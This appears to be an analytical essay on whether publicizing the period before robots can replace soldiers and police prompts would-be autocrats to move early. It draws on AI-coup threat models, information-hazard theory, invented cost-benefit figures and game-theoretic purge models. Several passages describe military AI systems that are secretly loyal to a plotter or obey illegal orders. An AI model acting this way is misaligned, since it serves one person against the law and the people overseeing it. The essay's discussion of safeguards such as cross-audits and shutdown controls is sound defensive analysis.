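# Does publicizing the period before robots can replace soldiers and police push would-be autocrats to act early?

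## What the window is and what publicity could change

Every government depends on soldiers, police and security officers to use force when it tells them to. These enforcers can refuse, stall or change sides, and rulers have to plan around that. Some researchers expect AI to weaken this dependence and capable robots to end it, but the two may not arrive together. The pre-automation window is the period after AI can do most intellectual work but before robots can do the work of soldiers and police. During this period, a ruler still needs human enforcers, and there is still time to decide whom the machines will obey.

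Anyone who wants those rules written has to explain why they are urgent, and that explanation may also reach aspirants, meaning people or small groups in a position to seize or extend power beyond lawful limits. If aspirants act sooner as a result, that harm counts against the benefit of alerting defenders. Defenders are the legislators, judges, officers, AI developers, journalists and voters who could adopt or uphold safeguards.

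### Why rulers need enforcers

A ruler needs many people to cooperate, and so has to care what they think, because they might prefer someone else. In an interview with the researcher Tom Davidson for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin gave the example of Vladimir Putin, who cannot collect Russia's taxes himself or hold all of its army's guns.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could gradually erode human influence, describes two ways this dependence restrains governments. A government cannot antagonize its security forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from. The forces can also refuse orders, either as whole organizations or as individuals. Much of this restraint probably operates without any disobedience, since a ruler who expects a refusal has good reason not to give the order. This makes the restraint hard to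 measure, because there is no record of orders that were never given.

Whether enforcers refuse depends heavily on what they expect of one another. Davidson, who works at the research group Forethought, explained this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014). Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so a military coup succeeds when its leaders persuade the rest of the army that it has already succeeded. Similarly, a hated government can survive because each soldier who dislikes it expects the others to keep obeying. Both outcomes depend on common knowledge, which is what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Davidson thinks common knowledge works strongly against a would-be autocrat in the United States, because military personnel there oppose breaking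 the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too.

Human soldiers and police are an unreliable check on rulers. *Military AI* (Probasco and Jang, 2025) opens with the My Lai massacre of March 16, 1968, when American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians. But the case for worrying about robots requires only that soldiers sometimes refuse orders and that rulers can't be sure when they will.

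### How machines could end the dependence

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the argument at length in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). They argue that even dictators rely on military personnel, civil servants and workers, and that this reliance spreads power through a society. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense, and that can run robots that fully replace human soldiers. With such systems, a leader could replace people with machines that obey one person.

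Armies would have their own reason to replace soldiers with robots, since none wants to fall behind a rival, and a crisis could lead them to deploy the robots before the rules for commanding them are finished. The three researchers sketch one scenario in which officials buy robot soldiers during rising tensions with another power, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, and the robots then carry out some illegal orders.

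A would-be autocrat would not have to replace the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when their leaders could keep other forces from intervening. As an illustration, Davidson said on AXRP that it would be enough if 10 percent of the military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. Afterward the new ruler could replace even close allies with machines, and strikes would be much less effective because AI could do the strikers' work. The same reasoning applies to existing dictatorships. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds an automated army and police force and uses them to put down uprisings.

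Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect considerable pressure for military AI to follow the law, and they do not assume that it will serve rulers by default. They argue that the outcome depends on who writes the rules of command, and that leaders have the motive, and often the authority, to write them in their own favor.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure rather than more. It argues that machines aren't loyal in the human sense, because a regime can't frighten or punish software as it can an officer, and that automation also creates a mass of redundant and disaffected citizens. This may well be right about how such a regime would end, but it does less to show that nobody would try to establish one. Davidson thinks a leader who knew the AI was unreliable would be unwise to hand it an army, but one who wrongly trusted it might do so.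 When an aspiring autocrat chooses to act therefore depends more on their beliefs about the machines than on the machines' actual reliability.

Hadshar, one of the three Forethought researchers, gives a different reason for doubt. In her own interview with 80,000 Hours, she said she mainly imagines softer methods than robot armies, such as turning public opinion against opponents and striking deals with other powerful groups. If she is right, a shortage of capable robots protects a country less than the idea of a window suggests, because a would-be autocrat could make much progress toward taking power before needing any.

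### How long the window might be, and whom it favors

There may be hardly any window. Forethought's researchers note that once AI can automate research on its own software and hardware, the dangerous capabilities might all appear around the same time. They also cite Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once production scales up.

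Forecasts of robotics differ widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated a related question, when AI systems and their robots could keep themselves going and growing without human labor. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra suspects the problem is their "brains", which AI progress would fix. Lee points to hands, batteries, durability and repair costs, and thinks that putting 100 million or more cost-effective robots into use would take 10 to 20 years even with a good prototype.

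Robotic enforcement, meaning internal security by machines with few or no human enforcers, could come well before either date, because a security force is a much smaller undertaking than a self-sustaining economy. Davidson also cautions that robots replacing soldiers one for one is a simplification, and expects hundreds of different systems controlling different equipment. The window would then close gradually, and at different times for different jobs, since guarding a building is easier to automate than searching an apartment block.

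In the debate, Lee also gives a fair picture of life inside the window. He thinks AI could in theory run a whole society, with people wearing cameras and earpieces and following its instructions, a decade or more before robots could do everything those people do. But he doubts that people would put up with it.

That doubt helps the defenders. As long as an unlawful order needs a person to carry it out, that person can refuse, and a legislature or court that rules against a leader can hope that officers will heed the ruling. Defenders can use the time to settle how military AI takes orders. The Forethought proposals include training it to follow the law, buying it from several suppliers and making sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, likewise urge acting now on robots that combine general AI with dexterity and mobility,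 rather than waiting until the technology is fully deployed.

After the window closes, whoever commands the robots gains the advantage. Davidson gives the example of a president who can order drones to clear a protest, which he could not have done before he had a robot army.

If an aspirant's position will improve when robots arrive, he has a reason to wait, which complicates the worry about publicity. Seizing power while soldiers can still refuse orders is dangerous, and an aspirant who fails may lose everything. Acting early makes sense only if waiting is dangerous too, for example because the aspirant may lose office before the robots come, safeguards may be in place by then, or somebody else may seize power first. So anyone arguing that publicity triggers early action has to show that it makes waiting look worse.

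### Three early moves

An early move is a step that a would-be autocrat takes sooner than planned because they believe the window is closing. There are three main kinds.

- Faster procurement: a president orders armed robots for the palace guard years before the army has asked for any.
- Purges, the removal of officers or officials because the ruler doubts their loyalty or fears their strength: a head of state retires the generals who would insist that military AI refuse illegal orders.
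- Early consolidation: a governing party fills the constitutional court with loyalists this year because the court may soon rule on who can command autonomous weapons.

All of these put the would-be autocrat in a position to decide who controls the robots when they arrive, and none requires a working robot army.

They are also hard to tell apart from ordinary government. Armies have reasons to automate that have nothing to do with domestic power. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will replace human operators because AI systems are faster, potentially cheaper and free of human limitations. According to an article in War Room, published by the US Army War College, totalitarian regimes want autonomous systems both because recruits are growing scarce and because soldiers may one day challenge the regime. An outsider who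 sees only the contract for such a system cannot tell which motive was behind it. The Forethought researchers point out that leaders may also want personally loyal AI for everyday convenience, without any plan to seize power.

Leaders purged officials and packed courts long before robots, so these steps too could have other causes. A step counts as an early move only if a belief about the window led someone to take it sooner than they otherwise would have. A robot purchase looks more suspicious if the machines suit crowd control better than foreign war, if the chain of command runs to one person, or if the government drops an existing schedule soon after its leaders start talking about replacing soldiers. Even then, a nervous neighboring country or a cheap offer from a manufacturer might explain the change.

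### Four beliefs that publicity could change

Most basically, publicity could change whether a ruler believes machines can replace soldiers and police at all. A ruler who had never considered this would learn that one of the oldest limits on power, the need for human enforcers, might disappear. The natural response would be to fund the research, order early models and build up a supplier. Purges are a less obvious response, because a ruler who still needs the generals has reason not to provoke them.

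The second belief is about when replacement will be possible. A near date makes purges more tempting, because a ruler who expects robots in three years might accept a weakened and resentful officer corps for that long, but would be reckless to accept one for thirty. A near date also raises the value of still being in office when it comes. A distant date should encourage patience. Informed people like Cotra and Lee differ by decades on the date, so publicity can spread anxiety about it more easily than knowledge of it.

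The belief that safeguards are coming encourages a would-be autocrat to consolidate power early, targeting the courts, legislatures and regulators that would adopt or enforce the rules. It may also encourage signing contracts before the rules apply. The Forethought researchers favor protections that no one can easily remove alone, such as terms of service that a government cannot rewrite by itself. Durability makes these protections better, but it also gives a would-be autocrat a stronger reason to act before they exist.

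The same researchers give a reason to think that news of safeguards would mostly help. They suggest that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they happened to get an easy chance. Opportunists have no plan to bring forward, and would probably lose interest on hearing that the chance will not come. Committed planners are the ones who would act sooner. Whether publicity pushes would-be autocrats to act early therefore depends largely on how many are of each type, which is unknown.

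The fourth belief, that rivals are preparing, could encourage all three moves: buying robots before a rival does, purging officers who might side with a rival, and taking over an institution to keep it out of a rival's hands. It can sway even a leader who is not especially ambitious and would have been content to stay within the law, because that leader may decide that somebody will control the robots and that it had better not be the other side. On AXRP, Davidson was asked whether an executive might spread loyal AI partly to stop other people's coups. He said this was possible if a coup by an AI company seemed plausible, but he had not thought of it as a main motive and expected the executive's main aim to be centralizing power.

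Publicity can change an aspirant's plans even if it teaches them nothing about robots. It will often add little to the first two beliefs, which concern technology, because a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company has advisers who can read Forethought's report as easily as anyone. It can do much more to change the other two, which concern what other people intend. A public campaign for safeguards is evidence that safeguards may be coming. And a leader who has privately worked out that robots could replace soldiers may not know that rivals have worked it out too. Once the idea is widely reported, it becomes common knowledge, and each of them has to assume that the others are thinking about it. These effects make it harder to judge publicity as an information hazard, a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information.

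No study has tested whether any of this happens. A direct test would compare the plans of aspirants who had heard about the window with those of similar aspirants who had not, but people planning to exceed their lawful powers keep their plans secret. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), counted only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk that AI concentrates power, and wrote that nobody knows yet what works. The available evidence is indirect. It includes arguments about when to speak openly of dangers, formal models and laboratory experiments on acting before an opponent does, historical cases of rulers and officers who faced a deadline, and statistical studies of purges, rival forces and coups. It also includes records of what followed when people publicized other dangers, what governments have bought and whom they have dismissed, and what defenders did after earlier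 warnings.

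## The argument over speaking openly

Much of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He catalogued such risks without trying to determine how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of information.

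A warning about the pre-automation window fits this definition only partly, because Bostrom excluded false information. Rulers do depend on enforcers, and some researchers do expect machines to end that dependence, but the date is a forecast that could prove wrong. If an overconfident forecast prompts a purge, the officers suffer just as much, but the harm comes from an error and is easier to prevent, since writers can avoid overstating what anyone knows about the date.

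Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, in which specific information such as the genome of a lethal virus creates the risk, from idea hazards, in which a general idea is enough. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. Publicizing the window mostly poses an idea hazard, because the window can be described in one sentence and a head of state with a defense ministry needs no detailed plan to act on it.

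Bostrom notes that simply showing something is possible can also encourage others to copy it, and he worries that one government's surveillance database could inspire a worse government elsewhere. By the same reasoning, the first state to police a city with robots will probably spread the idea further than any article could. Researchers who keep quiet until then would only delay its spread. The delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to build safeguards, but they are unlikely to do that if nobody has told them why safeguards are needed.

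An attention hazard is a risk that grows when someone draws attention to an idea, even if people already know it. Bostrom explains that someone who wants to do harm has countless options and has to search for the ones that work. Public discussion of the worst vulnerabilities shortens that search. According to a 1999 al-Qaeda message, warnings from the group's enemies drew its attention to chemical and biological weapons. An ambitious president likewise has many ways to entrench himself, such as patronage, emergency laws and friendly broadcasters. He probably already knows that drones don't mutiny, but hearing experts worry about it might move drones to the top of his list and give him a deadline. Bostrom warns against assuming that an idea can do no further harm once it is public, so more publicity could still do harm even though Forethought has already published its report.

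Bostrom is also wary of secrecy. An adversary who notices someone trying to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Margaret Thatcher's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a memoir he calls rather dull, helped make it a bestseller. He adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to act as though it did not exist.

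The advice to speak openly has some force here, since would-be autocrats with expert advisers can learn about the period before robots can replace soldiers and police even if researchers don't publicize it. A junior legislator, a local reporter or an army captain who might resist them has no such advisers, so researchers who say nothing keep the information from these defenders more than from would-be autocrats.

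Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, a plain-language guide to Bostrom's terms, also points out that a hazard is a risk, not a certain harm. Its author adds in a comment below the guide that information can carry a risk of harm and still be worth sharing on balance. So calling the window an information hazard doesn't settle whether people should talk about it.

### How a warning could backfire

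Hadshar describes work on preventing power concentration as "a bit of a minefield". She thinks it could provoke opposition from people who would gain from such concentration, give power-seekers ideas, or set off a scramble for power. She wrote this in a long public article about the danger, so she evidently believes speaking openly can be worth the risk. But she advises most people, for now, to keep the problem in mind rather than work on it directly.

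Opposition matters because safeguards need votes and signatures. A governing party with no opinion on who should command military AI may form one when it hears that campaigners want to restrain it. Hadshar described a broader version of this problem in her interview with 80,000 Hours, in which the whole subject becomes partisan and people reject a safeguard because they associate it with the left or the right. Davidson, also interviewed by 80,000 Hours, said that raising awareness is unambiguously good for some causes but not for this one, because of polarization.

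Forethought's researchers reply that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to want strong protections. They appeal to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which means choosing rules without knowing what position one will hold under them. A president who might use robots to stay in office might also lose everything to robots controlled by a general, an AI company or the next president. Davidson thinks a seizure of power probably won't happen, mainly for a similar reason. Power is widely spread today, people can see the danger coming, and nearly all of them would lose by it. This reply also supports speaking openly, because people can hardly unite against a danger that nobody has mentioned.

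Hadshar doubts that a shared interest is enough. In the interview she pointed out that elites are divided over existential risk from AI, even though a catastrophe would hurt them too, and that AI companies and the US government already pursue dominance without knowing they will win. People who own capital may become so rich that they give up their political rights.

Bostrom's typology suggests another weakness in Forethought's reply. He uses the term unveiling hazard for the risk that support for a policy will collapse when people learn how they personally will fare. A leader who can see that his own agencies will command the first capable robots already knows how he will fare, so the reply should be most convincing early, while nobody knows who will be ahead. The reply also fits awkwardly with Forethought's proposal that AI projects disclose what their systems can do, because disclosure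 that helps defenders notice a danger also helps leaders work out who is winning.

Hadshar suggests judging the risk of giving people ideas by asking what each kind of actor already knows. She is not a technical person and doubts she would think of a technical route to power that the head of an AI company had missed, but she might notice something that a head of state in a country with little AI had not. By this reasoning, publicizing the window would mainly risk giving ideas to rulers who buy their equipment abroad and have had little reason to think about robots. These rulers can't get robotic enforcement until somebody sells it to them, which limits one kind of early move, but they can purge officers and take over courts at any time.

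Forethought answers that safeguards could remove easy opportunities to seize power before opportunists ever contemplate doing so. Davidson gave 80,000 Hours a fuller account. The executive he finds most realistic has no plan for a takeover and takes whatever next step brings a little more power. If AI companies already publish the rules that their systems follow, lying about those rules becomes riskier, and such a person may take a different path and never intend to seize power.

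Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson, objected that leaders considering a power grab would undermine the controls from the start, so only harmless companies would end up with them. Davidson answered that the controls will at first look like ordinary protection against misuse by staff, so even someone who might later be tempted to seize power could accept them. He added that legislators could eventually require them.

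This is a good answer for leaders who have no plan, but publicity comes before safeguards, which may take years. In the meantime, a would-be autocrat has heard the idea, can still act on it, and can see defenders trying to take away the opportunity. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power. The answer would be stronger if defenders could get safeguards adopted without first alarming anyone, for instance by arguing for them on ordinary security grounds.

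Saying more might also help. Bostrom observes that partial information is sometimes the danger, and that the best response may then be to supply the rest. Someone who has heard only that robots will soon replace soldiers has a reason to hurry, but learning that the robots could be secretly loyal to their manufacturer would give that person a reason to hesitate. Hadshar likewise thinks that power-seekers may be less willing to rely on AI if they fear it could turn on them.

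A scramble for power could draw in even unambitious leaders. Hadshar writes that if everyone believes everyone else is consolidating power, they may try to seize it first. Bostrom would classify this as a norm hazard, a risk that information will upset the expectations on which a social norm depends. Honest people do well in a society with little corruption, but if they come to believe that most others are cheating, they may start cheating too, which can make the belief true. Restraint among politicians and generals could break down in the same way. Bostrom also notes that people who cooperate over repeated dealings may stop once they know which round is the last, and leaders might see a widely accepted date for the arrival of robots as a last round.

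Forethought hopes that building a broad consensus now would let powerful actors keep each other in check. Its researchers also want outsiders to see who is using the most capable AI and for what, which should calm people who fear a rival's secret preparations. On AXRP, Davidson suggested that two companies train their systems separately and audit each other's for hidden loyalties. Both systems could even control the same robot, with one operating it and the other able to shut it down.

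Arrangements like these would take time to build, and they would do little to reassure a politician who thinks an opponent is about to capture the constitutional court. Some safeguards could even look like a rival's attempt to gain power. Hadshar gives the example of government oversight of AI companies, which would make it harder for a company to seize power but might make it easier for officials. A company executive could reasonably see such a law as the start of the scramble. This worry has the weakest reply of the three, because a consensus restrains people only while they trust one another to keep it, and a scramble begins when they stop.

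### A worked comparison of benefit and cost

The following example uses rough numbers, all invented, to show how these arguments trade off. For one country, it compares speaking openly about the window with saying nothing.

Suppose that, if nobody speaks, there is a 10 percent chance that someone seizes power after robots can replace soldiers and police. Suppose also that publicity makes it 10 percentage points likelier that the country adopts safeguards, and that the safeguards would remove half the risk. The benefit of speaking is the product of the three:

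10% × 10% × 50% = 0.5 percentage points.

In other words, speaking lowers the chance of a later seizure from 10 percent to 9.5 percent.

Real estimates of the starting risk are not much more reliable than invented ones. Davidson also said 10 percent when AXRP asked him in 2025 for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, and he called the number "very made up". He reasoned that a coup might need two uncertain steps, each about 40 percent likely, although that gives 16 percent. He then wondered whether the total should be higher still, because either an AI company or a head of state could carry out a coup. In his earlier 80,000 Hours interview, he declined to give a figure and said only that he could not confidently put the chance of a tiny group seizing control of the country below 1 percent.

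For the cost, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the relevant aspirants had not thought of the window. If they hadn't, there is a 5 percent chance that they hear of it and move early, and an early move has a 25 percent chance of success:

30% × 5% × 25% = 0.375 percentage points.

On these figures speaking wins, by 0.125 points.

But that leaves a 70 percent chance that the aspirants already knew. They learn nothing about robots from the publicity. They do learn that defenders are now alert and that safeguards may be on the way. Suppose this adds just a 1 percent chance that they move early, with the same chance of success:

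70% × 1% × 25% = 0.175 percentage points.

The total harm is now 0.55 points against a benefit of 0.5, so speaking openly does more harm than good. The result changed because of a reaction with a probability of one in a hundred among people who learned nothing new about the technology. Considering only the risk of giving people ideas would have wrongly favored speaking.

Similarly small changes to the assumptions reverse the result again. If publicity raises the chance of safeguards by 12 percentage points instead of 10, the benefit rises to 0.6 points. If early moves succeed 20 percent of the time instead of 25, the harm falls to 0.44 points.

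Hadshar's three worries affect different parts of the calculation. Opposition reduces the 10 points that publicity adds to the chance of safeguards, and could turn that gain into a loss. The danger of spreading ideas is the 30 percent multiplied by the 5 percent. A scramble would raise the 1 percent, perhaps by a lot, because one aspirant's early move gives the others a reason to follow. The example treats the aspirants as if they decided together. If five of them each had an independent 1 percent chance of moving early, the chance of at least one early move would be almost 5 percent, even before any of them reacted to the others.

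Some aspirants who seize power early would have seized it later anyway. Publicity changes only the timing of their seizures, so they should not count toward its harm. If one in ten successful early movers is like this, the harm falls from 0.55 points to 0.495, and the benefit of speaking openly again slightly exceeds it. The true share could well be larger, since people who would gamble on an early move are probably more likely than others to have tried eventually.

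The comparison also treats all seizures as equally bad. A ruler who takes power before the robots arrive still depends on human enforcers. A ruler with loyal robots might stay in power indefinitely, according to Forethought, though Hadshar is skeptical of claims that any regime would last forever. Someone who thinks a later seizure is twice as bad as an early one would double the benefit, to the equivalent of 1 point, and would then favor speaking by a comfortable margin. But an early usurper who stays in power until the robots arrive gets them too. With a shorter window, more early usurpers will last that long, which weakens the case for treating early seizures as less bad.

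The example also omits another risk of speaking openly. It counts only the early moves that publicity might provoke, but a newly informed would-be autocrat may instead decide to wait, do nothing suspicious for years, and then try to take command of the robots when they arrive. If publicity leads many people to plan this way, it raises the 10 percent risk that it was supposed to reduce.

Three quarters of the early moves in the example fail, and the effects of these failures are harder to judge. A failure might expose the would-be autocrat and persuade the legislature to adopt safeguards, or it might weaken the court and remove the army's most independent officers.

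Each figure calls for a different kind of evidence.

| Quantity | Invented figure | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a later seizure if nobody speaks | 10% | Mostly forecasts; past coups needed human soldiers |
| Added chance of safeguards | 10 points | What defenders did after earlier warnings |
| Share of the risk that safeguards remove | 50% | Statistics on rival armed forces and coups, a loose parallel to dividing command of military AI |
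| Chance that aspirants did not already know | 30% | What governments have bought and what leaders have said |
| Chance that newly informed aspirants move early | 5% | What followed when people publicized other dangers |
| Added chance that informed aspirants move early | 1% | Rulers and officers who faced a deadline; formal models and laboratory experiments on acting first |
| Chance that an early move succeeds | 25% | Statistics on purges and coups |

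Of these figures, the chance that aspirants did not already know may be the easiest to investigate, because governments publish budgets and leaders make speeches. With the other figures unchanged, and without the correction for people who would have seized power anyway, speaking openly is the better choice whenever that chance is below 25 percent. At 5 percent, the total harm falls to 0.3 points. Evidence that rulers are already thinking about replacing soldiers would be a worrying sign of their intentions, but it would strengthen the case for telling everyone else.

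## What formal models and laboratory experiments predict

In the worked comparison, the case for speaking openly could depend on a 1 percent chance that would-be autocrats who already knew about robots would still react to a public warning by acting early. No model can provide that probability, but a formal model can show, from stated assumptions, who gains by acting now rather than later and what kind of news would change the answer.

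Political scientists built most of the models below to explain coups and wars, and none deals with robots that replace soldiers. The models still support the earlier point that a ruler who expects loyal robots has a reason to wait, and they draw attention to the people who expect to lose power when the robots arrive.

### A model of purges

Some dictators dismiss powerful officers and survive, while others provoke a coup by trying. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) explains the difference with a two-period game between a ruler and his officers, who act as a single player. Each side knows the other's position and sees every move.

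1. The ruler chooses how hard to purge. This effort, c, can be zero or any positive number, and any purge at all costs him a fixed amount k.
2. The officers see the purge and either attempt a coup at once or wait. A coup now succeeds with probability p1. The winner gets a prize π, the loser gets nothing, and the game ends. The whole country is worth 1, and π is less than 1 because fighting destroys something.
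3. If the officers wait, the second period begins and the purge takes effect. Their chance of a successful coup, which would have been p2, falls to p2/(1 + c).
4. The ruler offers the officers a share of the country's resources. They accept it or attempt a coup with their reduced chance.

The solution starts from the last step, where the officers will accept any share worth at least as much to them as a coup, πp2/(1 + c), and the ruler offers exactly that. A harder purge therefore reduces the share he must offer. In the first period, the officers tolerate the purge as long as this future share is worth at least as much as a coup now, πp1, so the hardest purge they will tolerate is c = p2/p1 − 1. The ruler purges exactly that hard, provided the cost k is no more than π(p2 − p1), the amount by which the purge reduces the officers' share.

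Suppose π = 0.8, p1 = 0.2 and p2 = 0.4. A coup now is worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the officers, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 if there is no purge. The hardest purge they will tolerate is 0.4/0.2 − 1 = 1, which halves their later chance of success to 0.2 and their share to 0.16. Waiting is then worth the same to them as a coup now, so they don't strike. The purge raises the ruler's share from 0.68 to 0.84, a gain of 0.16, so it is worth making if k is at most 0.16.

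He can also purge too much. With c = 3, the officers could expect only 0.08 from waiting, so they would strike immediately. His own expected payoff would then fall to 0.64, even before deducting the losses from the purge itself.

In this model, the ruler purges only when p1 is below p2, that is, when the officers are weak now and likely to recover. This contradicts an older view that rulers purge when they most fear a coup. Sudduth objects that officers who pose a serious threat can hit back before the purge weakens them. A ruler who has just taken power in a coup is in a better position, because everyone has seen that enough armed people support him. Sudduth later tests this prediction on records of real purges.

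### Adding a forecast about robots

Sudduth did not extend this model to robots, but p2 is a natural place to put the forecast. Sudduth lets the officers' later strength differ from their present strength for reasons unrelated to purges, such as the state of the economy or a foreign threat. An expectation that machines will soon do soldiers' work is another such reason.

If the forecast lowers p2 from 0.4 to 0.1, the ruler has no reason to purge the officers, because the robots will weaken them anyway and a purge would reduce his payoff by k. The officers, however, would get 0.16 by striking and only 0.08 by waiting, so they strike. In the table, π stays at 0.8 and p1 at 0.2, and only everyone's expectations about the future change.

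| Officers' expected later chance (p2) | Value of waiting, with no purge | Purge effort (c) | Most the ruler would pay for a purge | What the officers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 2 | 0.32 | Wait |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.16 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | Strike now |

The forecast does cause an early seizure of power here, but the officers carry it out. Some of them might see themselves as defenders. But if the head of state has done nothing worse than order robots, they are overthrowing a lawful government because of what it might do later.

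News about safeguards has the opposite effect. If a credible law prevents the ruler from replacing disobedient soldiers with robots, p2 returns from 0.1 to 0.4. The officers then lose their reason to strike, but the ruler regains his reason to purge them. The calmest case in the table is the one where both sides expect the officers' power to stay the same.

A near date would also lower k, since the ruler could manage with a weakened officer corps until the robots arrived. But once p2 is below p1, lowering k makes no difference, because the officers will strike anyway, before the purge takes effect.

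The example also treats the forecast as certain, but real forecasts of robotics are far from certain. Suppose the officers think robots will arrive by the second period with probability q. Their expected later chance is then 0.4 − 0.3q, which falls below 0.2 only if q is greater than two thirds, so officers who gave robots even odds would wait. On these numbers, a writer could do real harm by overstating how certain the date is, but might do none by reporting that forecasters disagree.

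### How much depends on the assumptions

The most doubtful assumption, for this purpose, is that the ruler cannot offer the officers anything in the first period. In the robot example, the officers would be 0.08 better off striking than waiting. A pay rise or promotions worth slightly more than that would keep them loyal, and the ruler would gladly offer them, since he would keep about 0.84 instead of the 0.64 he could expect if he faced a coup. Sudduth says in a footnote that letting the ruler buy off the officers would be a useful extension, and that the ruler would still have no reason to purge. But when power shifts far enough and fast enough, no offer is sufficient.

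Purges in the model also take time to work because, according to Sudduth, dismissed officers keep their influence over their supporters for a while and loyal replacements need time to take control. Killing many officers could work at once, but it is rare, and a ruler who can do it usually controls the secret police already. If a purge did work immediately, the prediction would change. Suppose the ruler could halve the officers' present chance of success from 0.2 to 0.1 before they struck. His expected payoff would rise from 0.64 to 0.72, so a purge would be worthwhile if its drawbacks reduced that payoff by less than 0.08. The ruler would then purge officers to defend himself against a coup that the forecast had encouraged.

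The model also assumes full information. If only the ruler believes the forecast, the officers still expect their chance to be 0.4 and see no reason to hurry. He could purge them without provoking a coup, but halving a later chance of 0.1 would save him only 0.04, compared with 0.16 when he expected them to recover. He would probably do nothing and wait for the machines. This is the quietest outcome, but it leaves defenders least prepared, which is one reason to tell them.

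### Promises about future power

A ruler who expects to control robots could promise the officers that he will never use them to push the army aside. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) examines whether such promises can be believed. Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is always some peaceful division that both would prefer. Wars can still happen because each side misjudges the other, but Powell argues that they can also happen without any misjudgment, because a side that is about to become stronger cannot bind itself to keep sharing afterward. Its opponent foresees this and uses force while it still can. Powell's examples include coups, civil wars and preventive attacks.

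Powell states the condition for fighting as

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

Here M₁ and M₂ are what each player could secure by force, B is the total value to be divided, and δ is the weight both players give to the next period. The left side measures how much stronger player 1 is about to become. The right side is the surplus the players can share by not fighting. If the shift in power is larger than the surplus, the weaker player cannot promise enough to prevent a fight.

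When both sides are very patient and the shift happens once, the condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the fraction that fighting destroys and Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning. In the purge example, fighting destroys 20 percent, so the shift must exceed 25 percentage points. If the officers' chance of a successful coup falls from 0.2 to 0.1, they lose 10 points, so the ruler can buy them off and the coup in the table never happens. If it falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the loss of 30 points is above the threshold and he can't buy them off. A forecast of robots should therefore be most dangerous in countries where the army is strong today.

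The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, because the condition compares the surplus with the shift in a single period. If robots take over enforcers' jobs one at a time, each step may be small enough to bargain over. Powell discusses a model by James Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that brings military strength. The states never fight as long as each concession changes the odds of winning only slightly, because one state takes a little more each time and leaves the other just indifferent between resisting and giving way. They fight when a single piece of land, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly.

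The arrival of a complete robotic palace guard might be that kind of jump. But a smooth transition is still risky for defenders, because if a would-be autocrat accumulates power in small steps, they may never reach a point where resisting looks better than accepting the next step.

Powell's argument applies equally to a president who expects to lose office or face new safeguards. A safeguard that legislators announce years in advance and then impose all at once is therefore riskier than one they phase in or adopt quickly, because the president can see the loss coming and has time to prevent it.

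A rising side can also reassure others by limiting its own future strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) points out that states create demilitarized zones and abandon weapons programs to do this, and asks why they don't always do so. A head of state could similarly agree that armed robots will need orders from two separate authorities. This would reassure the officers only if they believed he couldn't cancel the arrangement once the robots arrived, so the durable protections that Forethought favors would reassure them more than a promise would.

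### What a ruler can hide

Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) models a dictator who uses his position to gain power at the expense of his allies, while they try to deter him by threatening a coup. As Sudduth describes this theory, the dictator succeeds because his allies fail to notice in time, and he would not try if they could see everything he did.

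Sudduth replies that purges usually happen openly. Saddam Hussein, for example, typically named officers he suspected of disloyalty in front of their colleagues. In Sudduth's model, officers see the purge happening but tolerate it because they are too weak to resist.

The two accounts imply different effects of publicity. If a ruler's allies fail to react because they haven't noticed, warning them what robots could do for him should make them more watchful and him more careful. If they fail to react because they are weak, the warning adds little. Each account could be right about different early moves. A ruler can't easily hide the dismissal of a famous general, but he can describe riot-control robots as equipment for the border, so publicity seems more likely to deter suspicious purchases than purges.

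Research by Debs and Monteiro supports this, with a qualification. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, they found that a military build-up never leads to war if everyone can observe it and it takes time to pay off, because the threat of attack deters the state from starting it. War requires uncertainty about whether a build-up is under way, so states that want to change the balance of power keep their investments secret or ambiguous. A public warning about robots would make people more suspicious of purchases without revealing the contracts. Defenders would do better if the contracts were public too, because suspicion alone could lead officers to act against a government that was only replacing old equipment.

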